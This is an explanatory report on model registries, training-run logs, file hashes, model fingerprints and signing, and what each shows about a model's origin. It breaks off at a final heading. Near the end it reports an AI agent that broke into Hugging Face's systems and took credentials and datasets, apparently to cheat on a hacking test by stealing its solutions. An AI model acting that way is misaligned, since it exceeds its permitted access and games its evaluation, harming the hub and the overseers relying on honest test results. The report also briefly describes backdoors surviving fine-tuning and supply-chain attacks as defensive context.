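# Fingerprints and provenance metadata in model registries, and what they show about a model's origin

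## Model registries and the meanings of "origin"

A model registry is a database of trained AI models. For each version of a model, it stores the files or a pointer to them, along with the model's name, its publisher, the training run or parent model it came from, and sometimes a note that somebody has checked it. Many companies keep private registries of their own models. Hugging Face, the main public registry, lets anyone upload or download models. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) puts the number of model repositories there at 2.9 million in July 2026.

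People consult these records for different reasons. A security team may want to know whether a model inherits a flaw from an older one, while a lawyer may want to know whether the older model's licence still applies. A government buyer may care mostly about the publisher's country. All three would probably ask "where does this model come from?", but each needs a different answer.

### What a model file contains

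A model file consists mostly of weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and that largely determine what it does. The file groups them into arrays called tensors. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* describes the layout of safetensors, the company's file format. The first eight bytes give the length of a header, which lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file. The rest of the file is the raw numbers. A program can work out the model's size and much of its design from the header, but not who trained it or on what data. The header can also include a block of free text, where whoever saves the file can write anything.

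Hugging Face built safetensors to replace pickle, PyTorch's default file format, because opening a pickle file can run arbitrary code. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) reports that in February 2024 researchers found roughly one hundred models on Hugging Face with malicious code that ran on any machine that loaded them.

GGUF, another common format, packs the weights, the settings and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into the units a model reads) into a single file. Its specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, defines optional fields for the author, the organization and any parent models, with a name, version and address for each parent. These fields are typed text, and anyone can edit a parent's name without changing the weights. They can look like a property of the model because they are stored in the same file as the weights.

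### How developers make new models from old ones

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so few organizations do it. Most developers start from an existing checkpoint, a copy of a model's weights saved at one moment, which they can build on in four common ways.

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights by continuing its training on a smaller, more specific dataset. LoRA, a variant that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter, which works reliably only with the exact checkpoint it was trained against. Quantization stores the same weights at lower precision to save memory, usually without further training. A model with seven billion weights takes up roughly 15 GB, and one quantized copy that Bin Adil and Aamir examined took up 4.4 GB. Merging combines the weights of several models, often by something close to a weighted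 average, so a merged model has several parents.

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". The student can differ from the teacher in size and design, and it need not contain any of the teacher's weights. Fine-tunes, quantized copies and merges keep their parents' weights in altered form, so comparing weights can reveal the relationship. That comparison may reveal nothing about distillation, so Bin Adil and Aamir exclude it from the scope of their weight-comparison tool.

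These steps can be combined. One person fine-tunes a base model, a second merges the result with a related model, and a third quantizes the merge and uploads it under a new name. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million Hugging Face models as family trees that link fine-tuned models to their parents, and found sprawling lineages that varied widely in size and structure. Models with the same parent tended to resemble each other more in their metadata and descriptive pages than a parent resembled its child. A close resemblance in those traits is therefore weak evidence that one model descends directly from the other.

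### Company registries and public hubs

A company's internal registry tracks a model from training to use. MLflow, an open-source tool for managing models, links each registered version to the training run that produced it and lets staff add their own labels. Kubeflow's *Overview*, the introduction to a similar tool, describes an imaginary company that wants to predict which customers will leave. A data scientist trains several candidates, registers them and flags the best. An engineer looks up the latest approved version and puts it into service. An analyst later traces the running model back to its training data. All three work for the same company, so if an entry looks wrong they can ask the colleague who made it.

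On Hugging Face, a public hub for sharing models, the uploader writes a "model card". Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes it as a text file with a block of metadata at the top. Many software libraries fill in part of this metadata automatically. The uploader can name a parent model in the optional `base_model` field, and the hub then shows the parent on the model's page and lets users filter by it. Nobody verifies the field, and Bin Adil and Aamir describe the resulting family graph as "almost entirely on the honor system".

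A company uses both systems whenever it downloads a model from a hub, fine-tunes it and registers the result. It may have an excellent internal record of the fine-tuning run, but it relies on whatever the uploader chose to write about the model's earlier history.

### Six questions about origin

In August 2026 researchers at the technology company Cisco and at VAIL, a company that identifies models by their behaviour, tried to separate the different things that people mean by a model's origin. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don’t have passports*, distinguish at least six categories of information, which can be put as questions:

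- Organization: who developed, released, licensed or distributed the model?
- Weight provenance: which earlier checkpoints do its weights derive from, and by what steps?
- Data: where did the training and evaluation data come from, and what did people do to it along the way?
- Influence from other models: which models wrote its synthetic training data, labelled examples, or supplied critiques or reward signals during training?
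- Operational control: who hosts the running system, and who can update it?
- Behaviour: what does the model do when someone runs it, and which other models does it resemble?

Behaviour does not quite fit in this list, because Chang and colleagues treat behavioural resemblance as possible evidence about a model's ancestry, not as part of what ancestry means.

The answers often differ. Nvidia, an American company, publishes a family of models called Nemotron, and its documentation names checkpoints of Qwen, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, as the starting point for some of them. Calling those models American identifies their publisher correctly but is wrong, or at least incomplete, as a description of their weights. It is just as easy to overstate a model's ties to its publisher's country. Someone who runs a Chinese open-weight model on their own hardware may be using a system that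 its publisher cannot see into, update or switch off. The national label does not establish technical independence, but, as Cisco noted in a post about the same study, it helps to identify the accountable developer and the jurisdiction.

The evidence needed therefore depends on the concern. For leaked data or a sudden loss of service, Chang and colleagues point to hosting, update rights and ownership. Assessing inherited flaws requires information about weights, data and the influence of other models, plus direct testing. A buyer worried about dependence on a supplier needs to know which upstream models, datasets and licences are critical and whether substitutes exist. Sanctions and procurement preferences can simply use the publisher's domicile, as long as it isn't treated as a technical finding.

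Ancestry matters for security because relabelling or further training does not reliably remove a model's flaws. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which deliberately planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off, survived fine-tuning, safety training and even distillation. These specially constructed cases show that a model can pass a flaw to its descendants, but finding out whether a particular descendant has the flaw requires testing that model.

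### Which relationships count as descent

Even the narrowest of the six questions, the one about weights, needs a rule for what counts as descent. Cisco published one in 2026 under the name Model Provenance Constitution. It defines provenance as "the verifiable derivation history of a model's trained weights". Two models have a provenance link if at least one of five conditions holds:

1. Someone began training one of them from a checkpoint of the other.
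2. One is a student that a developer distilled from the other.
3. One is a mechanical transformation of the other, such as a quantized copy, a merge or a format conversion.
4. The two are byte-for-byte identical.
5. A chain of such steps connects them.

Cisco also lists eight kinds of similarity that do not count. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B share a name and a maker, but neither set of weights derives from the other, so they are independent under the rule. OpenLLaMA uses the Llama design, but its developers trained its weights from scratch, so it is independent too. Without these exclusions, Cisco argues, a licence claim against one model could extend to every model of the same design.

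Cisco's standard of evidence is strict. It accepts official documentation that names the parent and the method, verification of the checkpoints themselves (by matching hashes, comparing layers or rerunning a reproducible derivation script), or authoritative third-party analysis. In unclear cases the default label is "independent", because a false accusation has immediate legal and commercial consequences, while other reviews may still catch a missed link. Cisco accepts layer-by-layer comparison as evidence, yet Chang and colleagues, applying the same standard, say that statistical similarity between weights is not enough by itself. Presumably the difference is how exact the match is, and a heavily retrained model could fall somewhere in between.

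The boundary is harder to draw for distillation. Under Cisco's rule, formal distillation creates a provenance link but training on another model's synthetic data does not, at least for now, even though both can involve training one model on outputs collected from another. Cisco acknowledges that synthetic-data pipelines "blur the line between knowledge transfer and original training" and promises to revise the rule as practice changes.

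Others define origin differently. Suppose a developer has Gemma, one of Google's open-weight models, write a million answers, and trains a new model on them so that it performs like Gemma. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* expressly treat such a model as a "Model Derivative", for the Gemma models that the terms cover. Under Cisco's rule, the two models are independent unless the procedure amounts to formal distillation. On Hugging Face, the uploader can describe the relation to a base model as a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy, but none of these fits. A tool that compares weights would probably find no relationship. These four answers can differ even if everyone involved is honest. In this report, "weight provenance" therefore refers only to the derivation of the weights themselves, and distillation is named separately where it matters.

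### Logged claims and checkable claims

Each entry in a registry record is either a logged claim or a checkable claim. Readers cannot test a logged claim, so they have to trust whoever wrote it. "We trained this model on licensed text" is normally a logged claim. A claim is checkable if somebody other than its author can test it against the files, a signature or a measurement. "This file has the following SHA-256 hash" is checkable because SHA-256 is a standard procedure that computes a short value from a file's exact bytes, and anyone with the file can repeat the computation.

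Whether a claim is logged or checkable doesn't determine whether it is true. Many logged claims are accurate, and a check can show that a claim is false. Checking also depends on access, since a customer who can only query a model over the internet has no file to hash.

Claims about training are especially hard to move out of the logged group. With ordinary software, an outsider can sometimes rebuild a program from its source code and confirm that the result is identical to the published file. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this fails for trained models because graphics processors do not always carry out operations in the same order. The resulting tiny rounding differences compound over millions of training steps, so two runs of the same procedure produce different weights. A hash can confirm that a file is the one the publisher released, but it doesn't show how the file was made. The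 developer's log of the run is the only full account, so outsiders must rely on indirect tests.

A checkable claim can also include a logged one without making it more reliable. If a GGUF file names a parent model, the file's hash covers that name along with the weights. A matching hash shows that the name hasn't changed since the publisher computed the hash, but the publisher may have entered the wrong name.

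"Fingerprint" is the most confusing term here because some registries and researchers who study lineage use it in nearly opposite ways. These registries use it for a file hash, which is useful because any edit to the files changes it. Palo Alto Networks' *Manage AI Model Versions Using Content-Based Fingerprinting* describes a registry that computes a "fingerprint" from a model's contents and registers a new version whenever the value changes. Google Cloud's *Use fingerprints to verify package version identities* uses the word for a SHA-256 value computed over the names and hashes of all the files in a software package. AWS's *ModelDigests* uses the term "digest" instead. For lineage researchers, a fingerprint is a set of measurements that stays similar after most edits, including fine-tuning and quantization, so it can connect a model to its relatives. From here on, "file hash" has the first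 meaning and "model fingerprint" only the second, whatever label a product uses.

### An invented record

The record below, the company and both models are invented. The record combines fields typical of a company registry with the parent field of a public hub.

```
name:                 heron-7b-chat
version:              3
publisher:            Fenmoor Labs
storage_address:      store://fenmoor-models/heron-7b-chat/3/model.safetensors
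training_run_id:      run-4b81e6
sha256:               9f2c7a41e05b83d6c1f48a7e2b90d35f6ae8174cb2d903f75e61c08ab4d7f219
base_model:           saltmarsh/tern-7b
verification_status:  verified
```

The record directly addresses only two of the six questions. The publisher field addresses organization, and `base_model` and the run ID address weight provenance. The run ID might also lead a reader with access to Fenmoor's logs to the training data. No field covers the influence of other models or control over a running system. "Verified" would cover behaviour only if it refers to some test of behaviour, and the record does not show who verified what.

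Someone who has only the model file can check the hash but nothing else. The parent is a logged claim, though someone who also had the weights of tern-7b could compare the two models to see whether the claim is plausible.

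## How registries log the training run behind a model

In the invented record for heron-7b-chat, only the line `training_run_id: run-4b81e6` points to an account of how Fenmoor Labs trained the model. A run is the log of one execution of a training script, including its settings, measurements and saved files. How much to trust that log depends on who wrote each part. This is easiest to see in MLflow, because its code and documentation are public.

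### From a training script to a registry entry

MLflow's *Model Registry Workflows* uses a small example, a random forest (a simple model built from decision trees) trained on artificial data. The steps would be much the same for a language model, though the files would be far bigger.

The script opens a run, which has its own ID. It puts two settings, a maximum tree depth of 2 and a random seed of 42, into a dictionary and trains the model with them. It then logs the settings and the model's error on test data with separate MLflow functions, and saves the model's files under the run with a third, `log_model`.

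The scikit-learn library trains the model, and the script then reports the settings to MLflow, which plays no part in the training. The logged settings are correct because the script passes the same dictionary to both libraries. If the script had instead passed a depth of 5 to the logging call alone, the run would show 5 and the model would be the same.

Registering the model gives it a name and a version number. The script can do this as part of `log_model`, or someone can do it later with `register_model`, using an address that starts with `runs:/` and contains the run ID. A lower-level function, `create_model_version`, takes the storage address and the run ID as separate arguments. With a `runs:/` address, both come from one string, so a mismatch is very unlikely. With separate arguments, a caller who reuses old code and forgets to change one of them could pair a run with the wrong files.

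### Which fields the software fills in

Databricks' *Create Model Version* documents the same operation on a commercial platform that hosts MLflow. It lists what the caller sends and what the server returns, so for most fields, readers can tell which of the two supplied the value.

| Field | Who supplies it | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | Caller | Where the files were at registration |
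| Run ID, run link | Caller | Which run to look up |
| Version number, timestamps | Software | When registration happened, and in what order |
| User ID | Software | Which account registered the version |
| Status | Software | Whether registration finished |
| Tags, description | Caller, who can edit them later | Whatever staff chose to write |
| Aliases | Staff, who can move them | Which version has the name at the moment |

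Databricks describes the run ID as "for correlation", which seems about right. A reader can use it to find the run, but it does not itself show that the run produced the files at the source address.

The user ID is better evidence than a typed name because the caller's request has no field for the ID. But it can be empty. It is `None` in the sample output in MLflow's guide, which dates from 2020. Even a correct user ID identifies only the account that registered the version, and a colleague or an automated job may have trained the model.

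An alias is a movable name for a version of a model. A team might give the name "champion" to version 1 and set its live service to load whichever version has that name. If someone moves the name to version 2, the service switches to version 2 the next time it loads a model. An investigator who reads that the service "ran champion" needs a date and the alias's history to work out which version that was.

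The status field records the state of a version's registration, not the model's quality or origin. MLflow's *Enum Class ModelRegistry.ModelVersionStatus* defines three values: registration is pending while the server performs background tasks, registration has failed, or the version is `READY`, meaning "ready for use". In the MLflow 3.0 development source, `READY` is the default value when the software creates a version object. The call in Databricks' *List Latest Versions* returns only versions with that status. Staff usually record approval separately, in a tag.

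The table has no file hash because MLflow has no field for one. No such field appears in the 3.0 development source, among the eighteen fields on MLflow's current reference page, *Class ModelRegistry.ModelVersion*, or in MLflow's highlights for recent releases up to the current 3.18.0. If Fenmoor used MLflow, somebody would have had to add the `sha256` line to the record, probably as a tag. Staff can edit tags, so the line would be only as reliable as the people and scripts with permission to change it. Anyone with the file could still check the hash against it.

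MLflow 3 added another layer between the run and the registered version, a "logged model" with its own ID. According to Databricks' *Logged Model*, the caller supplies the ID of the source run and sends the request that marks the logged model as ready, while the software fills in who created the entry. Users can log a training setting only once, and trying to overwrite it with a different value produces an error. This makes a setting harder to tamper with than a tag, but it also makes a mistaken value harder to correct.

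### What a dataset digest covers

A run can also log its datasets. For each one, MLflow stores a name, a source address and a "digest", a short value that usually depends on the data's contents. It can also store a list of the columns and summary statistics. In the documentation's example, a table of 4,898 wines has the digest `2a1e42c4`. Anyone with the same table can recompute the digest and compare the two, so the digest is one of the few parts of a run that someone other than its author can test.

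The value of that test depends on the type of dataset. For ordinary tables, MLflow bases the digest on the data's content and structure. MLflow also offers a metadata-only type for data that is too large or too restricted to store. Its digest covers only the name, source and column list, so the contents could change completely without affecting it. I expect large text collections, the usual training data for language models, to be logged as this type, if they are logged at all.

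To save time on large evaluation datasets, MLflow 3.3.1 hashes a sample of rows from the beginning and the end, so an edit in the middle would not change the digest. The digest is also only eight hexadecimal characters long, which allows about 4.3 billion values. That is enough to catch an accidental change, but not to stop someone who deliberately searches for altered data with the same digest.

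For tables held in pandas, a common data library, MLflow computes a digest only if the caller has not supplied one. The caller can also supply the source address. One example in MLflow's documentation splits a file into training, validation and test sets and gives all three the same source, so reloading that source returns the whole file. Anyone recomputing the training set's digest would also need the code that made the split.

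Even a correct digest does not show that the model was trained on the data. In the wine example, the script logs the table with the label "training", but the line that would train a model is only a comment, so running the script would record a training dataset even though no model was trained.

### Automatic capture and typed notes

Logging by hand depends on engineers remembering to do it and getting it right, but some platforms collect part of the information themselves. AWS's *SageMaker Model Registry now supports model lineage to improve model governance* (2024) announced that SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning platform, would automatically capture the datasets, training jobs and deployment endpoints connected to a model. According to MLflow, Unity Catalog, Databricks' central catalogue of data and models, tracks the notebooks, datasets and experiments behind each model. It also stores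 an identifier for the user who created the version. Its update call can change only the version's comment, so an employee cannot use that call to replace the run linked to an existing version with one that looks better.

Anyscale, a company that hosts large computing jobs, says its platform automatically records how each job uses data and models, without engineers having to change their code. When a job starts, the platform loads plug-ins for MLflow and a data-handling library. The plug-ins emit an event whenever the job reads or writes data, or logs or loads a model. The platform links each event to the job that produced it.

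The main benefit of automatic capture is that the record no longer comes entirely from the person who wrote the training script. If a plug-in logs each table the script reads, an engineer can't leave one out by forgetting it, and leaving one out on purpose would take some effort. But a logged read doesn't prove that the model was trained on the table, since a script may open a table only to count its rows. A script that fetches data through a library the plug-in doesn't monitor may leave no record. The company running the platform still controls the log, so automatic capture helps its own auditors much more than its customers.

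A model registered on a platform that automatically records training jobs may have been trained elsewhere. AWS's *Automatically register SageMaker AI models with SageMaker Model Registry* explains that registering a model through MLflow also creates a version in SageMaker's registry. A reader would need to find the training job before concluding that SageMaker recorded the training.

Kubeflow's client, which is still in alpha, relies much more on notes that users type in. In the examples in Kubeflow's *Model Registry Python Client*, the caller connects to the server with the author name "Ada Lovelace" and later uploads a model with the author name "Mr. Trainer". Kubeflow's *API Reference* lists the author as a required argument and the user's access token as a separate, optional one. Neither page describes a check that the name belongs to the account behind the token. Unless an installation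 adds such a check, the author field is an unverified claim, and the server's access logs, if it keeps any, would be better evidence of who registered the model.

### Where the chain breaks

MLflow advertises that its lineage enables "full reproducibility" and lets users trace exactly how a model was trained. This claim is too strong for large models, because repeating the same training procedure normally produces different weights. Reproducing or tracing a model also requires every link from the registry entry back to the data to be present and working.

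Imported models are probably the most common exception. MLflow's guide explains how teams that trained a model before adopting MLflow can load the saved file and register it. If they log the loaded model in a new run, the registered version will have a run ID, but that run will document only the import. MathWorks' *MLflow MATLAB Fluent API* documents the same registration function for MATLAB and also allows registration from a local folder. It mentions keeping a run ID for models that come from a run or from an existing version with a source run, but not for models from local folders. Kubeflow's client can import a file directly from Hugging Face. In all these cases the model was trained elsewhere, so the registry can hold only what the importer knew about the training.

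The record of Fenmoor's fine-tuning run has the same gap, since the run presumably started from the finished weights of tern-7b. To learn about any earlier training, a reader has to follow the `base_model` field to someone else's record.

Sometimes a run exists but the reader cannot open it. Companies often keep development and production separate, and MLflow lets them promote a model by copying its version from one registered model to another, so the run may stay in the development workspace. MLflow adds a direct link if the run is on a different server from the registry, and Databricks' *The ModelVersionInfo object* includes the ID of the workspace that holds the run, but neither the link nor the ID gives an auditor permission to open the run. Since version 3.17, MLflow administrators can also let someone read an experiment while denying access to particular kinds of content inside it,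 including runs. Databricks reduces the problem by showing a logged model's settings and measurements in the registry, as its *Model Registry improvements with MLflow 3* explains.

Deletion is more serious, because the ID can remain after the log it refers to is gone. To someone who has only the ID, a deleted run and a hidden one may look the same. An older version of the software library from Snowflake, a data-platform company, handles this well by marking each item in a lineage as active, deleted or masked, where "masked" means that the viewer lacks permission. An auditor can then tell whether to request access or look for a backup.

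Dataset entries often stop matching the training data without any visible sign. Kubeflow's example logs a dataset with a name, an address, a schema and a profile but no digest. If the owner later adds or removes rows, the entry still looks complete, and a reader cannot tell that the data at the address has changed since the run. The example also gives the source type as "local" although the address is in Amazon's S3 cloud storage. These are only placeholder values, but they show how little the fields constrain what a caller writes.

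The model files have the same weakness. The source field holds an address, so someone with write access to the storage could replace the files without changing the version number, run ID or status. Since version 3.15, MLflow can also transfer large files between a user's machine and cloud storage without sending them through its tracking server. Databricks' older workspace registry copies each model into a secure location that it manages. This limits who can replace the files, but a reader would still need a hash from the time of registration to show that nobody had replaced them.

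### What run-4b81e6 lets people confirm

An auditor inside Fenmoor with access to the run, its storage and the computing cluster's usage records can confirm that run-4b81e6 exists, see when it took place and read its settings. They can then download the model file saved under the run and compute its SHA-256 hash. If the hash matches the `sha256` line in the registry record, the registered file and the run's file are the same. This is probably the most useful single check, because it tests a link between run and model that had only been typed in.

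The run might still not have produced the file. A colleague with permission to create runs could have saved a finished model under a new run and logged plausible settings. To check for this, the auditor can search the cluster's records for a job of about the right size at the right time, since fine-tuning a model with seven billion weights takes substantial computing time. The auditor can also recompute the dataset digests and test whether the model gets roughly the logged scores on the logged evaluation data. A clear mismatch would be a good reason to distrust the run. If everything matches, a false account is much less likely, because somebody would have had to fake records in several systems, but the auditor has not proved that these data and settings produced these weights.

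An outsider can do almost none of this. MLflow run IDs are 32 hexadecimal characters long and look like hashes, but nobody can derive one from a model file. A customer who has only the ID cannot tell whether the run exists. If Fenmoor sends them an export of the log, they learn more about what Fenmoor says it did, but they still have to trust that the log is accurate.

The ID still has some use to them, because it commits Fenmoor to one particular run. A customer who keeps a dated copy of the record, and whose contract includes a right to audit, can later use the ID to request that run. Fenmoor would then have to produce it or explain why it is missing.

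## File hashes and signatures

A customer who cannot open run-4b81e6 can still check the `sha256` line in the record for heron-7b-chat by hashing the model file themselves. The hash has 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. It is far longer than MLflow's dataset digests, and nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as an existing one.

### What a mismatch means

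Any edit changes a file's hash, so copies of the same model can have different hashes. Adding a sentence to the free-text block in a safetensors header changes the hash, although every weight stays the same. Splitting the file or converting it to GGUF also changes the hash. So does quantization, although the quantized copy still descends from the same parent. A mismatch between two hashes doesn't show whether the files differ by one character in a note or contain unrelated models.

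A file hash helps trace a model's lineage only when it matches another file's hash. A match shows that the two files are identical, which is enough to catch someone who uploads another developer's model under a new name. But the copier can avoid a match by changing a single byte.

This causes the most trouble with quantized copies, because many people who run models on their own computers download a copy that a third party quantized. In principle, an outsider could check such a copy by quantizing the original weights again and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026) tested this in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, using llama.cpp, a widely used program for making GGUF files. On a single machine, the same build produced the same bytes every time. On two machines with different types of processor, standard builds produced different bytes in three of the four formats they tried.

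The hashes differ because some builds combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds slightly differently from two separate ones. This occasionally changes the scale the program chooses for a block of weights, and therefore the numbers it stores. When Liu and Tsai turned off this behaviour with one compiler setting, all four formats matched across both machines, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model they checked. With the standard builds, two honest people can quantize the same model in the same way and get files with different hashes.

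Few publishers record enough for anyone to repeat their work. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded the full build environment, partly because GGUF has no field for it. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of the 198 repositories.

Publishers could easily fix much of the problem behind the result of zero out of 198, because most of the missing information would fit in a few lines of a model card. Liu and Tsai also tried to reproduce eight quantized files from four repositories whose publisher disclosed more than most. The model card alone was enough for only one file. Seven matched on an ordinary x86 processor once Liu and Tsai used the right compiler setting and copied each tensor's precision from the published file's header. The eighth, which the publisher had made with an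 older version of llama.cpp, never matched.

### Fetching a model by name or by hash

Hugging Face stores a SHA-256 hash for each large file. Its repositories use Git, which keeps the history of a set of files but handles very large files badly. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the repository therefore holds a small "pointer file" while the data sits in remote storage. The pointer contains the large file's size and SHA-256 hash. According to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*, the hub's newer storage system, Xet, includes a second hash for finding the file in its own storage.

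Each saved change to a repository is a "commit", and Git computes the commit's ID from the files and the history before it. One of those files is the pointer, which contains the hash of the weights, so the commit ID indirectly fixes that hash too. A program that requests a particular commit therefore specifies the exact bytes it should receive.

Many programs request a model by name instead, such as `saltmarsh/tern-7b`, and accept whatever the hub currently stores there. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, showed that when someone deleted a Hugging Face account, a stranger could register its name and publish a different model at the old address. When a model is transferred to a new owner, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so users notice nothing if the old account is later deleted. If a stranger then registers the old name and recreates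 the model's address, the redirect stops working and the same requests reach the stranger's model.

Saraf and Balassiano of Palo Alto Networks tested this by registering abandoned names. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two platforms for running models, both deployed their substitute models. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names anyone could claim. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose publishers had disappeared and blocking their deployment. In September 2025, the researchers wrote that the general risk remained.

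Requesting a specific commit largely prevents this substitution, because the stranger's new repository would not contain the old commit and the request should fail. However, the user also stops receiving corrections until somebody updates the commit ID. Pinning a commit also doesn't help a user who chose the wrong model in the first place.

A commit ID specifies which version to download, but the recipient still relies on the hub's servers to send the matching bytes. To verify them, the recipient has to recompute the hash, which adds very little time if done during the download. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, measured the added time for a 140 GB model. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to the download time, but hashing it afterwards added 53% because the computer had to read the whole file from disk again.

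### How model signing works

A hash identifies a file but not the person who approved it. A signature adds that link. The signer uses a private key to produce it, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for signing models, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, developed with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. It works in four steps:

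1. The signing tool computes a hash for every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and puts the manifest, the signature and the information needed for checking them into a separate file. The model's own files stay as they were.
4. The recipient's tool hashes the files again, compares them with the manifest, checks the signature and confirms that it came from the signer whom the recipient expected.

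Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the process with Granite 3.2, a small language model from IBM. Verification succeeds at first, then fails after the user deletes `config.json`, a settings file, even though the weights are unchanged. The process signs the folder as a unit because separate signatures for each file would all remain valid if someone combined an old settings file with new weights.

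Signing only the weights leaves a larger gap. Many models come with a text template that arranges a conversation into the form the model reads, and changing the template can change the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through such files that a signature on the weights does not catch. Signing the whole release and checking the signature at the time of use would prevent the attack, but the paper reports that such signatures are rare on open hubs.

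The most important part of step four is the last, checking who signed. In Red Hat's example, the user downloads IBM's model, signs it and then verifies it against the placeholder identity `foo@example.com`. This is normal use of the tool, since anyone can sign any files they have. Successful verification is therefore useful only if the recipient got the expected identity from a reliable source, such as a contract or the developer's own website, and not from a note beside the download.

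A signature on IBM's original weights does not cover a copy that somebody else has quantized. The person who quantized it can sign the new file, but Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest person could sign an altered file just as easily. To link the copy to the original, someone has to repeat the quantization and get the same bytes, or trust the person who did it.

### Signing with an account

A developer who signs files with a private key has to keep it secret for years and replace it if somebody steals it. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, offers a "keyless" method that replaces the long-lived key with an account login.

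The developer logs in through an identity provider, such as GitHub, which issues a token confirming the account. Sigstore's certificate authority accepts the token and issues a certificate linking the account to a new public key. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. The tool signs the manifest, and a public log records the signature and certificate. Anyone can later use the log entry to confirm that the manifest was signed while the certificate was valid, so the signature remains usable after the certificate expires.

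Companies can also use the log to notice misuse. If an employee signs an unauthorized model with Fenmoor's identity, or an attacker takes over the account, the signature appears in the public log. The log does not prevent either, and somebody at Fenmoor has to be watching it to notice. An outsider who checks the signature before Fenmoor reports the problem would see nothing wrong.

An automated training job with its own identity can sign the model as soon as training ends, which protects the files for longer than signing at upload. Google recommends this, as well as checking the signature at upload, at deployment and before anyone trains the model further. Google's guarantee assumes that nobody has compromised the training system. If somebody has, the job will sign whatever model the system produces.

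### Who signs models in practice

NVIDIA is the clearest case of adoption. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has used OMS to sign every model just before publishing it in NGC, its catalogue of models and software. NVIDIA is both the developer and the hub for the models it trained, so there is little doubt whose approval those signatures record.

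But the post's example of a "Signed" badge is on the page for Llama 3.1, a Meta model. NVIDIA's signature there shows that NVIDIA published those files. It doesn't show that Meta released the same files. Showing that would require a signature or hash from Meta.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's hub for datasets and models, automatically signs models that developers upload as usual. Kaggle acts as the identity provider, obtains a short-lived certificate through Sigstore and stores the signature with the model. Users can check the signature themselves or rely on the status that Kaggle displays.

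The signature is Kaggle's statement that a certain account uploaded these bytes, although it looks like the author's own because the certificate names that account. Kaggle both confirms the login and signs the files, and the author never handles a key. I think the signature is still useful, because it protects the files after upload and distinguishes the real account from an imitation, if users know which account is real. It protects much less against a failure at Kaggle. An intruder who controlled the login system could probably obtain valid signatures in any user's name, and these would appear in the public log but look like ordinary uploads.

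Hugging Face does not appear to sign uploads with OMS, though developers can upload their own OMS signature with a model. Hugging Face's documentation page *Signing commits with GPG* describes an older method. Git lets people enter any author name in a commit, so Hugging Face lets users sign their commits with GPG. Hugging Face marks a commit as "Verified" if the signature matches a public key that the user has added to their account. The signature also covers the weights, because the commit ID depends on the pointer file that contains their hash.

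Unlike a Kaggle signature, a GPG signature comes from the author's own computer. The hub's check is the weaker part, because someone who took over the account could add a new key and get the same "Verified" mark. Someone who already has the author's public key can avoid this by checking the signature independently, but the key may be hard to find. In *Location of Public GPG Keys*, an undated thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user reported that local checks sometimes disagreed with the website because some keys were not public. The reply said Hugging Face had no common location for the keys at the time.

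A signature is also useful only if someone checks it. Kliukovkin found in July 2026 that checks on models downloaded at deployment were still manual. He proposed building these checks into KServe, an open-source platform for running models, so that a model with a missing or invalid signature would not start. The proposal was still under review.

### When someone breaks into the hub

An intruder who can change files on a hub can replace both a model's weights and the hash beside them, so a customer who downloads both will see a match. A hash from the same server as the file helps detect a damaged download, but it gives little protection against a compromised server. For that protection, the customer needs a hash that they saved earlier or got from somewhere else.

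If an author signs a model independently of the hub, an intruder who breaks into the hub can't sign replacement weights as the author, because the break-in doesn't give them the author's private key or login. They can still delete the signature file, so the customer's software has to reject unsigned models instead of skipping the check. They can also restore an older version that the author signed, perhaps one with a known flaw. Kliukovkin notes that an ordinary signature check would accept it, and suggests checking the expected model name and version too. Pinning the exact hash would also catch the substitution.

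In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent used a malicious dataset to get into part of Hugging Face's production systems and reached internal datasets and several credentials, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported five days later that OpenAI had traced the attack to its own models, which it was testing for hacking ability with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face later concluded that the agent was trying to cheat on the test by stealing the solutions.

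In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (its hosted applications). It made a firmer statement in its later timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes. The agent accessed five datasets that seemed connected with the test, and "no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces, or packages were affected."

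This conclusion comes from Hugging Face's own investigation, conducted with help from outside specialists. The recovered activity began on July 9, so anyone who had saved a model's hash before then could check that model for themselves. If the file in the same version still has the same hash, nobody has altered it. For models without an independent signature, these old hashes are probably the best evidence an outsider can get.

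### What the hash and publisher lines let a customer check

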